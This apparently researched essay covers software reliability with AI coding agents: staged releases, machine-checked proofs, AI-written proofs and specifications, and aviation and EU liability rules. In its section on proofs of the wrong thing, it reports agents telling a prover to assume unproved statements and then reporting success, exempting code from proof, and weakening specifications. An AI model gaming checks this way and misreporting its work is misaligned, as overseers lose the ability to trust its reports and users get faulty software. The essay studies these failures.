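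*AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) ranks this among AI's most consequential security discoveries so far. The discovery is good evidence that an AI audit can find flaws that survive expert review and years of heavy use. But nobody knows how many flaws the auditors missed. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP fixed seven more critical flaws in November, including one that an incomplete October repair had left in place.

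PHP was also a favourable case because people had written the code and a model examined it. Unlike with the Wisconsin auditors, there was no particular reason to expect the model to miss the same mistakes as the programmers. But if several groups could find the same flaws in PHP with AI, attackers with similar tools probably could too.

Finding flaws quickly creates work for the people who have to fix them. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the first week of a project with OpenAI to audit open-source software. The firm's engineers and the models found hundreds of bugs in 19 projects and submitted 64 pull requests. The firm warns that maintainers, who were already short of time, have to separate real flaws from plausible false ones. Fixes also have to reach users, and Greig cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of the vulnerable PHP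 systems might never receive the October fixes.

### Releasing to a few users first

A staged release can reveal faults that every earlier check missed, because it uses real requests from real users. Suppose a fault strikes one request in 10,000, at random. The chance that a trial of n requests includes at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

| Requests in the trial | Average number of failures | Chance of at least one |
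|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 10 | more than 99.9% |

An online shop that handles a million requests a day could send 1% of them, or 10,000, to the new version. The fault would have a 63% chance of appearing within one day and a 95% chance within three. Over those three days about three requests would fail, compared with about 300 if the shop had released the new version to everyone. Staged release works even if nobody understands the code, so it is especially useful for code that nobody has read.

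The shop also has to notice the failures. Suppose one request in 1,000 fails anyway, for reasons such as dropped connections. In a trial of 30,000 requests, the shop would expect 30 ordinary failures. Three more from the new fault would not stand out, because the count commonly varies by five or six by chance. In a trial of 400,000 requests, it would expect 400 ordinary failures and 40 from the new fault. The count would vary by about 20 by chance, so the extra failures would begin to show, but at 10,000 requests a day the trial would take 40 days. The shop could find the fault with far fewer requests by sorting failures by type, so that a new kind of error stands out even if it happens only once.

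Counting requests can also be misleading if the fault depends on the customer. Suppose it affects every request from one in 10,000 customers, perhaps those with an unusual character in their names. If the 10,000 requests in the trial came from 500 customers, there would be only about a 5% chance that any of those customers was affected.

Agents make long trials harder to arrange. A team that ships 20 changes a day and tries each one for three days would have 60 changes on trial at once. If something failed, the team might struggle to tell which change was responsible. It could combine changes into fewer releases, but then each release would contain more changes that could be at fault.

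Some faults produce no error. If the clinic's program accepted late cancellations, monitoring would show no problem, and the clinic might notice only when its doctors had more empty slots than usual. Engineers can catch such faults by running the old and new versions side by side on the same requests, acting only on the old version's answers, and comparing the two. This works well when a change isn't meant to affect the answers, but it is less useful for a new feature, because the old version has no answer to compare.

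Other faults stay dormant throughout the trial. A mistake in handling 29 February will not appear in a three-day trial in June. A version that receives 1% of the traffic may never come under heavy load. The Microsoft update that caused the email outage of November 2026 had already been through a gradual release. A longer trial helps only if the conditions that trigger the fault occur during it.

Withdrawing the new version limits further harm but can't undo a leak of patients' records. If the new version saved appointments in a format the old one can't read, the clinic may also lose every booking made during the trial when it switches back, unless it kept a copy in the old format.

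## Machine-checked proof, 1979 to 2026

Tests and staged releases cover only some of the inputs a program may receive, while a proof can cover all of them, including a booking for 29 February that a three-day trial in June would miss. In a machine-checked proof, a small trusted program confirms every step of an argument that the code meets its specification.

Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers from smallest to largest. The code that does the sorting is the implementation. One simple method, insertion sort, takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its place in a new list. The formal specification describes the result in mathematical language, without saying how to produce it. A first attempt might be "the output is in order":

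if position i comes before position j, then output[i] ≤ output[j]

Insertion sort meets a specification that only requires the output numbers to be in order. So does a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. A proof that this useless program meets the specification would be correct.

Requiring the output to be as long as the input rules out the empty list but allows a list of zeros. If the output must also contain the same values, a sorting program can still turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 1, 3. The specification has to require that each number appear in the output exactly as often as in the input.

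The proof for insertion sort follows the program step by step. The new list starts empty, so it is in order and contains every number handled so far, since there are none. Suppose both things are true at some later point, and the next number is x. The program puts x just before the first larger number, or at the end if there is none. Everything before x is then no larger than x, and everything after it is larger, so the list is still in order. It also contains every number handled so far, including x. Both things therefore remain true until the program has handled every number, however long the list is.

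In proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle, people write such arguments in a formal language, and a proof checker compares each step with fixed rules of logic. Users have to trust that the checker rejects any step that breaks the rules and that the mathematical description of the program matches what the computer will run. They don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. But the checker can't determine whether the specification is what they wanted.

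### The objection of 1979

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted that attempts to prove programs correct would fail. They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, discuss it, simplify it and use the result, and that nobody would do this for a proof about a program, which would be extremely long and dull. They imagined a programmer who gives 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines and the message "VERIFIED". They thought that message would never appear for a real program of any significant size.

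Some of their objections would hold even if it did. People's requirements are informal, so somebody has to translate them into a formal specification, and no proof covers that step. The proof is worth something only if the specification and the program were developed independently, but in practice people keep adjusting each to fit the other. Real specifications are also long and peculiar. The payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Since real programs keep changing, a proof about one version might not help with the next.

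They also warned that people who feel sure a design is right tend to remove the redundancy that would limit the damage if it failed. AECL removed hardware interlocks when it designed the Therac-25, although its confidence came from testing and past use rather than proof.

In *Letter to the Editor*, a reply in the same journal, a critic argued that the paper made excellent observations but drew some wrong conclusions. The critic thought the paper had contrasted sensible engineering with a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held.

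### seL4 and CompCert

In 2009 a team in Australia published a proof about seL4, an operating-system kernel. According to Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, the kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and its proofs take about 165,000 lines, or 19 for each line of code. Supporting material brings the total to about 200,000 lines. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, estimates that these lines would make a stack of paper half a metre high if printed, and that the whole project took about 25 person-years.

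The team wrote a specification of what each request to the kernel should do, then proved that the C code never does anything the specification forbids. Other people using the kernel had found 16 defects in it before the team began the C code part of the proof. The proof work exposed another 144, many of them simple slips such as typos.

The original proof covered 7,500 of the 8,700 lines. It assumed that the kernel's startup code, some assembly code, the hardware and the compiler worked correctly. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a later proof that the compiled machine code matches the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

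CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a proof that the code it produces behaves like the original program. Donaldson gives its size as about 6,000 lines for the compiler, 4,000 for the definitions of the languages involved, and 32,000 for the proof.

Programmers could also test CompCert without relying on its proof. A tool called Csmith writes random C programs, compiles each one with several compilers and compares the results. If the results differ, at least one compiler is wrong. Csmith found hundreds of bugs in GCC and LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Its developers reported in 2011 that it had also found bugs in CompCert's unproved parts, but none in the proved parts after about six years of computer time. That is strong evidence that the proof prevented real bugs.

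Tools that check programs can have bugs too. Researchers used programs generated by Csmith to test Frama-C, which analyses C code, and found fifty bugs. Frama-C also exposed mistakes in Csmith.

### The cost of changing proved code

seL4 refuted the prediction that nobody would ever verify a real system. The warning about change held up better. Adding a request that combined several existing ones took the team a day to program and less than a week to prove. But when the team added single-use permissions for replying to messages, it changed less than 5% of the code and needed about a person-year to repair the proofs. The new feature had broken assumptions that proofs throughout the kernel relied on.

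Automatic provers save much of this labour. In a language such as Dafny, the programmer adds a specification and some hints to the code, and a program called a solver searches for the proof. The order in which the solver tries possible steps depends on small details of how the problem is written. Renaming a variable can therefore make the solver run out of time before it finds a proof for code it proved the day before, even though the code is still correct.

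Donaldson reports that engineers at Amazon Web Services, which uses Dafny heavily, have seen small edits break proofs of seemingly unrelated code. In the system that decides who may use which of the company's services, the problem worsened as the code grew, until it delayed releases. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) says that verified software is rare mainly because proofs are expensive to write by hand.

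### When models began to write the proofs

Donaldson worked mainly on formal proof until 2015, then moved to fuzz testing because it found bugs in programs too large for proof to handle. In November 2026 he argued that AI might finally make proof practical on a large scale. He dates the change to the models of late 2025, which he used to complete a sizeable proof in Lean, a system he had never used.

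Donaldson's explanation is that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. A model can make as many attempts as it likes, and the checker rejects the bad ones, so a model's mistakes waste time but can't get a false proof accepted. He also expects models to repair proofs after changes and to get solvers working again when they have stopped. He is less hopeful about methods that search through every state a program can be in, because a clever model doesn't reduce the number of states.

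The largest example so far concerns xv6, a small Unix-like kernel used in teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) had Claude Code agents write proofs about its 6,657 lines of code. The work took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in subscriptions, plus rented computers. The proofs run to 1.6 million lines of Rocq, about 240 for each line of the kernel. They deal directly with the machine code and a detailed model of the processor, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The work also uncovered 11 bugs in xv6.

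Changes also took much less work with the agents. The researchers moved the proof to a new version of xv6 26 times and could measure the work for 25 of those updates. Most updates merely moved code to new addresses. The median took 35 minutes of agent time, and the longest, which also changed the specification, took about 12 hours. No update is known to have been as disruptive as seL4's new permissions, so comparing these times with a person-year overstates the agents' advantage. Even so, the 1979 objection about change is much weaker than it was.

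Two experts still had to direct the work, typing 6,058 prompts totaling 160,000 words. The agents were good at filling in proofs but bad at inventing the concepts that kept the proofs manageable. Several times an agent spent days adding definitions without getting closer to a result, and the researchers had to discard its work and start again with a clearer goal.

One of the main results is that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a list of errors. A kernel that never printed anything would satisfy this, so the result has the same weakness as "the output is in order". Kaashoek and Zeldovich point this out, and they ran the system to confirm that it does print. To know exactly what they proved, a reader would have to understand about 4,600 lines of their definitions and a 21,000-line model of the processor, in which they found a bug.

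### Correct proofs of the wrong thing

The xv6 researchers also had a proof that files would survive a power failure. But it assumed that the disk went back to its original contents at every restart, so it proved nothing about saved files. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full. They learned of it only late in the project, when they asked an agent whether all the work was finished.

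*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes two programs that passed every proof and were still wrong. Agents had written a large collection of security software for Philipp, and the prover had confirmed 49,280 statements about it. He spent about six hours supervising the work on one encryption method, FrodoKEM, while a junior developer had needed six weeks for comparable work. But the agent's version packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest of the method's standard sizes. It passed the published tests for that size and failed those for the larger ones.

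The other program implemented SSH, a standard for logging in to another computer securely. SSH computes each encryption key from several values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. Philipp discovered the error when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. Two copies of the agent's program would have communicated successfully, because both would have made the same swap.

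The proofs for both programs covered only errors such as reading outside an array. Nobody had specified the correct encoding or order, so the prover could not check either. A fuller specification could have exposed both mistakes, but only if its author had read the standards correctly.

Agents also weakened the checks. When Philipp's agent couldn't prove some statements, it told the prover to assume them and then reported success. After he banned this, it began exempting pieces of code from proof. Some of the xv6 agents changed specifications to make the proofs easier. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), an agent's comparison test passed because the file names were wrong and it had no files to compare. Independent review and testing caught several other faults in that project after the agents' own checks had passed.

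### Five hundred real bug reports

These projects had experts to notice a bad specification. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) studied more ordinary programming. It started from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with the fix that the project accepted and hidden tests for judging new fixes.

In one bug, the plotting library Matplotlib cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the plot's edges from a simplified set of points. The formal specification requires every point to lie within the edges and each edge to touch at least one point. Without the second requirement, a program could satisfy the specification by drawing an enormous frame.

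AI agents wrote a specification for each issue, using the report, the accepted fix and the tests. They translated the fix into a form that a proof system could handle. Proving every function that the fix relied on would have taken too long, so for functions the fix hadn't changed, the agents wrote axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. They tested each axiom by running the real function on random and chosen inputs.

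Ma and colleagues accepted a specification only if the fixed code met it and the original faulty code did not. They also made small changes to the fixed code and required the prover to reject most of the altered versions, much as mutation testing checks whether tests catch such changes. They compared the translated fix with the real one on at least 100,000 inputs. Other AI agents then looked for wrong programs that met the specification and correct programs that didn't. They did all this in three proof systems.

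They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to fix the 500 issues without seeing the accepted fixes or the hidden tests. The results for formal specifications are averages over the three proof systems:

| What the agent had besides the issue report | Fixes that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% |
| A proof system, and instructions to write its own formal specification | 84.8% |
| The location of the fix | 88.2% |
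| A correct formal specification | 95.1% |
| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% |

Passing the tests did not guarantee that a fix behaved like the accepted one. Another AI agent looked for inputs on which the two differed, and found some for 134 of the 425 fixes that had passed with no extra help. Ma and colleagues describe this as about a quarter of the passing fixes, but it is nearly a third of them and about a quarter of all 500 issues. Some of the 134 may be reasonable alternatives, since an issue report rarely specifies what should happen in every case.

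The English specifications led to the most passes, but only 80.0% of the issues had a fix that passed and also showed no differences in this search. With formal specifications, 94.2% passed a stricter test, which required a proof of the code and agreement from at least two of three AI judges that the code matched the submitted fix. That is good evidence for formal specifications, though the two figures come from different checks.

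The rise from 85.0% to 95.1% is large, and knowing where to make the change accounts for only about a third of it. But the correct specifications came from the accepted fixes and the hidden tests, which a team with an unsolved bug doesn't have. The result shows how well an agent can perform once somebody has worked out exactly what the program should do.

When the agent had to work that out itself, it gained nothing. In a separate test of specification writing, only 56% of its specifications passed an audit by three AI reviewers. The faulty ones usually described some of the functions involved correctly but left out others. Its specifications failed the audit for 92% of the issues it didn't fix, compared with 51% of those it did. Hard issues probably make both the specification and the fix more likely to be wrong, so this doesn't show that one mistake caused the other.

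A specification can also demand too little by covering too few inputs. For a clinic's booking program, a specification that applied only to appointments at least two days away would leave out every late cancellation. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, warn that a model may exclude valid inputs and so make its code easier to prove. They tested four models on 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python, and also found that the models' own specifications were a major obstacle.

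Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, report a much lower score, with the best model they tested, from late 2025, writing acceptable specifications for only 28% of 164 small problems. But a specification counted as acceptable only if a model proved that it allowed the right answer in every test case. When the same model tried to write these proofs for expert-written specifications, it succeeded for only 30%. The low score therefore mostly reflects how hard the proofs were for those models.

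### Which software suits proof now

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). De Millo and colleagues had used the same problem to show how mathematicians correct each other. In 1945 the mathematician Rademacher thought he had solved it, and Time magazine announced the result, but he was wrong.

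Nobody has to read all of Alpöge's proof to believe it, because Lean checks every step. People still have to check the final statement, which is short. It is that every point where a formula called the zeta function equals zero, apart from the negative even numbers, lies on a single line. Mathematicians have agreed on what this means for more than a century and a half, and unlike a software specification, it won't change at a customer's request.

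A clinic's booking program has no such statement. The doctors, the receptionist and the patients may disagree about late cancellations, and whoever writes the specification has to choose between them. The clinic may also change the rule next year. A complete specification, covering every screen and message, might be as long as the program, and the clinic's staff would find it much harder to check.

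Proof therefore suits software whose job people can describe briefly and expect to stay the same, especially if a failure would do serious harm. Encryption qualifies because published standards define the right answers. Compilers, kernels and the code that decides who may open a file are also good candidates. In his next project, Keystone, Donaldson aims to verify the software that runs language models for many users at once. A model's next piece of text depends on a well-defined calculation, so his team can try to prove that a fast program with many shortcuts gives the same result as the plain calculation. Similarly, a team rewriting an old program for speed can use the old version as the specification if it wants to keep the old behaviour, including any mistakes.

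In most other programs, a team could prove a few important properties and test the rest. The clinic might ask for proofs that only authorised staff can open a record, that no slot goes to two patients, and that a patient who asks for a free slot gets it. A receptionist could check all three rules in plain English, but somebody else would have to confirm that the formal versions match them. The clinic should still test the proved parts against real bookings, because ordinary tests caught Philipp's faulty encoder after the prover accepted it.

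## Rules, inspection and liability for software

Tests and proofs mostly persuade the people who run them. Passengers and patients never see that evidence, so they depend on someone who has a duty to check the software and answer for it when it fails. An AI agent can't take on that duty. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024 by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, warns that describing AI as if it were a person blurs who is responsible. It holds companies responsible for their products "regardless of how those artifacts are created".

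Most existing software law applies whether a person or a model wrote the code, so AI-written code is no less regulated than other code. But the rules are very strict for an airliner's software and minimal for an online shop's.

### Aviation's standard for software

Aircraft makers follow DO-178C, a standard from 2011 that sets out what a developer must show before software can fly. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one way to meet the law. A company may propose another, but if it chooses DO-178C it has to meet every objective for its software's level. The level depends on the worst thing a failure could do:

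| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as losing the aircraft | 71 | Every condition, shown to matter by itself |
| B | Hazardous, such as killing a few people | 69 | Every decision, going both ways |
| C | Major, such as injuries or a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount of the code |
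| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

One objective is to trace each requirement to the code that implements it. At the higher levels, someone other than the author has to do many of the checks. Developers derive the tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code they run. If some code never ran, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

The rule for Level A is easiest to see in an example. After landing, panels called spoilers rise from an airliner's wings and press it onto its wheels. They must never open fully in flight. Suppose the software lets them open if both main landing legs are compressed, or if the wheels are spinning fast. Four tests are enough to show that each of the three conditions matters:

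| Left leg compressed | Right leg compressed | Wheels spinning | Spoilers may open |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | yes |

The first two tests differ only in the left leg, the first and third only in the right leg, and the second and fourth only in the wheels. If a programmer forgot to check the right leg, the third test would fail. Two tests, one with every condition true and one with every condition false, would satisfy Level B but miss the mistake.

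None of these tests can show that the rule itself is a good one. In September 1993 an Airbus A320 whose software followed roughly this rule landed at Warsaw on its right wheels, on a runway so wet that those wheels did not spin up. The left wheels touched down about nine seconds later. Until then the software kept the spoilers shut, as the second test requires. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. Airbus later reduced the weight needed on each leg.

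DO-178C also doesn't attach a failure rate to any level. Nobody could test software long enough to confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours, so the standard requires evidence of careful work. That is a reasonable substitute, but it doesn't measure how often the software will fail.

Under the FAA circular, a developer must show the agency any of its records on request. If the agency decides not to take part, the developer meets the objectives for working with it by producing the documents. On the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing employees acting for the FAA did much of the checking. In two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the plane's flight-control software followed its requirements when it pushed the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. In 2020, Congress tightened the supervision of company employees who act for the FAA.

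The circular also covers the reuse of old code in new aircraft. Before reusing a program, a company has to examine the program's service history and resolve any problem that could affect safety in the new installation. If the company changes the program, it must work out what the change affects and what to check again. AECL did little of this when it reused software from its older radiotherapy machines in the Therac-25.

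### Tools whose output nobody checks

Programmers use many tools, and a faulty one can put an error into an aircraft or fail to notice one. If people check everything a tool produces, DO-178C asks nothing more of the tool. If the team relies on the tool and skips the check, it has to qualify the tool, which means producing evidence that the tool itself works. AdaCore, which sells programming tools to aviation companies, explains that the requirements depend on how much harm a tool's error could do. They run from grade 1, the strictest, to grade 5:

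| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the aircraft's software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Checks software, and lets the team drop some other work too | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Only checks software | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A coding agent belongs in the first row. For grade 1, its makers would have to specify what it should produce from any request, then show that it does. Nobody knows how to do this for a model that turns English into code. A company can still use an agent on Level A software, but it has to check the result as thoroughly as if a person had written it. The agent then saves the work of writing but little of the checking, which is usually most of the cost.

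Charrier (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *AI-Based Tooling*, presented at a workshop on safety-critical Linux systems. Charrier works for Wind River, which makes operating systems for aircraft, and thinks qualification fits AI badly because a model's results are approximate and vary. He wants a human in the loop until somebody updates the standard.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) takes a compatible position in a paper for a conference of regulators, writing that AI tools may need no qualification if their output is "fully and independently verified". Otherwise, a company should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The agency also warns that having a human in the loop is not enough. A reviewer who approves 2,000 lines a day has verified very little. A second agent running on the same model would also be a doubtful verifier.

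Both agencies have written far more about AI inside aircraft than about AI that writes ordinary code. The FAA planned to draft two policies in late 2024, one asking companies to disclose their use of AI and one on AI in the development of airborne systems. The FAA's *Q1 2026 Small Airplane Issues List* (2026) still puts AI software in a category with no standards or guidance, though that entry concerns AI in the aircraft's design. EASA's first proposed rules cover machine learning and leave generative AI, the kind that writes code, for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. A draft international standard includes an appendix on qualifying AI tools, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026).

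An engineer can trace AI-written code to its requirements line by line, because it is ordinary text. In this respect it is an easier case than a neural network inside an aircraft, which may have thousands of numerical weights that nobody can trace to a requirement. The FAA thinks language models might eventually trace requirements and test software more reliably than people do. It treats this as a research priority, but warns that models can invent material.

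### The European Union's product liability law

From 9 December 2026, a new European directive treats software as a product. Under its rule of strict liability, if a defective program injures someone, the manufacturer has to pay even if it took reasonable care. The law firm Reed Smith notes that manufacturers can't exclude this liability by contract, and that failing to supply security updates can itself make a product defective.

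Suppose a phone app miscalculates an insulin dose and a patient goes to hospital. Under ordinary negligence law, she would have to show that the company was careless, and the company could reply that its agents had run thousands of tests. Under the directive, she would instead have to prove that the app was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. An app is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, however many tests it passed.

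Proving a defect in software can be very hard for someone who has never seen the code. The directive therefore lets a court order the company to disclose evidence in a form people can understand. The court presumes that the app was defective if the company refuses, if the app broke a mandatory safety rule, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the technical questions are still too difficult for the patient, she may need to show only that a defect was likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions, but it will struggle if nobody there understood the code or kept records of how they checked it.

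A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Showing that its own tests missed the defect is not enough, and the defence should fail if ordinary fuzz testing would have exposed the defect. The directive allows countries to depart from this defence, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

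The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or damage to data used for work. If Replit's agent had deleted a European company's business records after 9 December, the company would have had to rely on its contract or on national negligence law. A clinic whose booking program accepted late cancellations would be in the same position. Many of the AI coding failures reported so far would therefore fall outside the directive.

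It is also unclear whether the AI company behind a coding agent could be liable. The directive covers makers of defective components, but an AI company would probably argue that it supplied a tool and that its customer made the product. The injured patient does not have to resolve this question, because she can claim against the company that sold the app.

EU countries have until 9 December to write the directive into their own laws. Reed Smith found that by August 2026 only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany planned to have its law in force on 9 December, and its parliament held a first reading in March, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026). If a country misses the deadline, patients there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, but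 courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

The EU has also corrected the starting date so that the new law covers products sold from 9 December. The original text covered only those sold after that day. Products sold before that date stay under the previous law.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties before anyone is harmed, whereas product liability begins only after an injury. The Act covers most software and connected devices sold in Europe, though aircraft, cars and medical devices have their own rules. Because it is a regulation, it takes effect without national legislation.

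Under the timetable adopted in 2024, manufacturers have had to report security problems since 11 September 2026. When a company learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to warn the authorities and 72 hours to send a fuller report. The other main duties start on 11 December 2027. A manufacturer must then assess risks, ship products without known exploitable flaws, list the outside components it uses, and normally supply security updates for at least five years. It must keep technical documents for at least ten years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single place for companies to send the incident reports that several EU laws require.

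Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, most manufacturers will assess their own products. The act requires an outside assessor only for some more sensitive types, such as firewalls. It covers security rather than reliability in general, so a booking program that gave two patients the same slot could comply fully.

### American law and the licence

In the United States, the licence a customer accepts usually determines who pays when software fails. In 1993 the builder M. A. Mortenson used a program from Timberline Software to prepare a bid for work at a Seattle hospital. A bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline had known about the bug and had given some other customers a corrected version. But its licence limited any claim to the price of the program, and in 2000 the Washington Supreme Court upheld that limit.

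Contract terms that limit a software seller's liability don't always hold. American courts seldom let a seller exclude liability for injuring a consumer, and a patient hurt by a radiotherapy machine can sue its maker over defects in the machine, including its software. A cap on liability may also fail if the seller was grossly negligent. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines put its losses at $500 million, while CrowdStrike argued that the contract capped its liability at a few million dollars. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence. CrowdStrike had sent the update to all its customers at once instead of releasing it in stages.

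AI companies commonly supply their tools "as is" and leave the customer to check the output. Several promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over AI-written code, but they don't offer to cover losses caused by its bugs. The customer may pass the risk on through its own licence, so the loss may fall on the person who knew least about how the program was written or checked.

### Rules that practitioners make

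Open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, have had to decide whether to accept AI-written contributions. Gentoo, which distributes a version of Linux, banned them in April 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics. NetBSD, another operating system, presumed such code was legally tainted and accepted it only with its core team's written approval. The Linux kernel's guidelines allow AI assistance, but the human who submits a change must review it and take responsibility for it. Only a person may add the line certifying the right to contribute the code, and a separate line should name the AI tool.

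Linux's approach of requiring disclosure seems better for reliability than a ban. Maintainers can't reliably detect AI-written code, so a ban mostly stops honest contributors, while disclosure leaves a record to consult after a failure. But taking responsibility for the code means answering questions and fixing bugs, not accepting legal liability, since the kernel's licence disclaims any warranty and contributors owe users nothing if they disappear.

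Some insurers have moved to exclude AI risks rather than cover and inspect them, as Hartford did with boilers. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for professional liability. If a program fails because of ten lines that a model wrote and a person edited, the insurer and the policyholder could argue for years over whether such a clause applies.

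Others are trying something closer to Hartford's method. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, combines a written standard for AI agents with audits and insurance. Its job is harder than Hartford's was, because a fault that one popular model writes into many programs could produce thousands of claims in the same week. Boilers exploded one at a time, so premiums from thousands of sound ones could pay for each accident.

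A third proposal is to license software engineers, as American states license the engineers who sign plans for bridges. Texas began licensing engineers in 1937, after a gas explosion destroyed a school and killed about 300 people, and recognised software engineering in 1998. A national exam for software engineers followed in 2013. Only 81 people took it before the examiners dropped it in 2019, largely because few employers required the licence.

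Supporters of licensing software engineers, such as the computer scientist David Parnas, argued that the public needs to know who is qualified. A licensed engineer also has grounds to refuse an employer who wants to ship too early. ACM, the main American society for computing, opposed licensing around 2000 as premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. Programmers had no agreed body of knowledge to be tested on, and a licence could have given the public false confidence.

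Coding agents strengthen the arguments both for and against licensing software engineers. Somebody has to answer for work that no person wrote, but a licensed engineer may normally sign only for work done under their close supervision. An engineer who signed for thousands of unread lines a day would break that rule. Amazon's reported sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes has the same weakness. Licensing could work for a few dangerous systems, where the engineer has time to study the design and the power to stop a release.

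### Comparison with boiler inspection

By the 1910s, outsiders were examining boilers, owners or inspectors were keeping records, and engineers were changing the rules after explosions. Arrangements for software differ in how much of this they provide:

| | Does an outsider look? | Does someone keep records? | Do failures change the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Yes, though regulators delegate much of it | Yes | Yes, after public investigations |
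| EU product liability | Only after harm, if someone sues | Not required, but records help a defence | Slowly, through court rulings |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Only for sensitive products | Yes | Possibly, since authorities now receive reports |
| US licences | Only if the customer insists | Only if the contract requires it | Seldom, because many disputes settle privately |
| Open-source policies | Yes, the project's maintainers | Yes, in public | Yes, but only within each project |
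| Insurance | Sometimes | If the insurer asks | Yes, once there are enough claims |
| Licensing | At the engineer, rarely at the software | Of the engineer's qualifications and conduct | Sometimes, through the licensing board |

Aviation comes closest, and its biggest advantage is probably the public accident investigation. Boiler inspectors had something similar in the Brockton inquest. Ordinary business software has no equivalent, so when one company's software fails, other companies seldom learn what to check for.

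### Would stricter rules slow useful software?

Opponents of regulation have a good historical case. German builders went without beamless concrete floors for about fifteen years while the building code caught up, and software changes much faster than construction methods. Applying Level A to an online shop would cost far more than the failures it prevented. Slow approval can also be dangerous. PHP's emergency fixes in October would have protected nobody while they waited for an inspector. A rule that a person must read every line might remain in force long after better checks existed. Volunteers, unlike large companies, can't afford compliance departments.

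The usual reply is that duties can vary with the harm a failure would do. DO-178C already works this way and sets no objectives for software that can't affect safety. EASA wants the effort of checking AI to match the risk and how far people rely on it, and the FAA warns that undue burdens on low-risk uses would stop companies from gaining experience. The European product liability law lets companies choose their methods, and the EU exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Rules like these would place no duties on someone who has an agent write a script for holiday photographs.

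This reply is persuasive, but it depends on somebody sorting programs correctly. In aviation, a safety assessment assigns each program's level, and the regulator can see it. Elsewhere, the company that chooses the category would usually have to pay for a stricter one. The maker of a spreadsheet also can't know that a hospital will use it to calculate doses, so in such cases it would make sense to place the duty on the hospital.

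Agents may also make compliance much cheaper, since they can draft requirements, tests and the documents that link them. That weakens the objection about cost, but it also makes the documents weaker evidence that anyone was careful. Inspectors would have to rerun some of the tests and plant a few faults to see whether the company's checks caught them, just as boiler inspectors raised the pressure themselves instead of accepting the owner's word.
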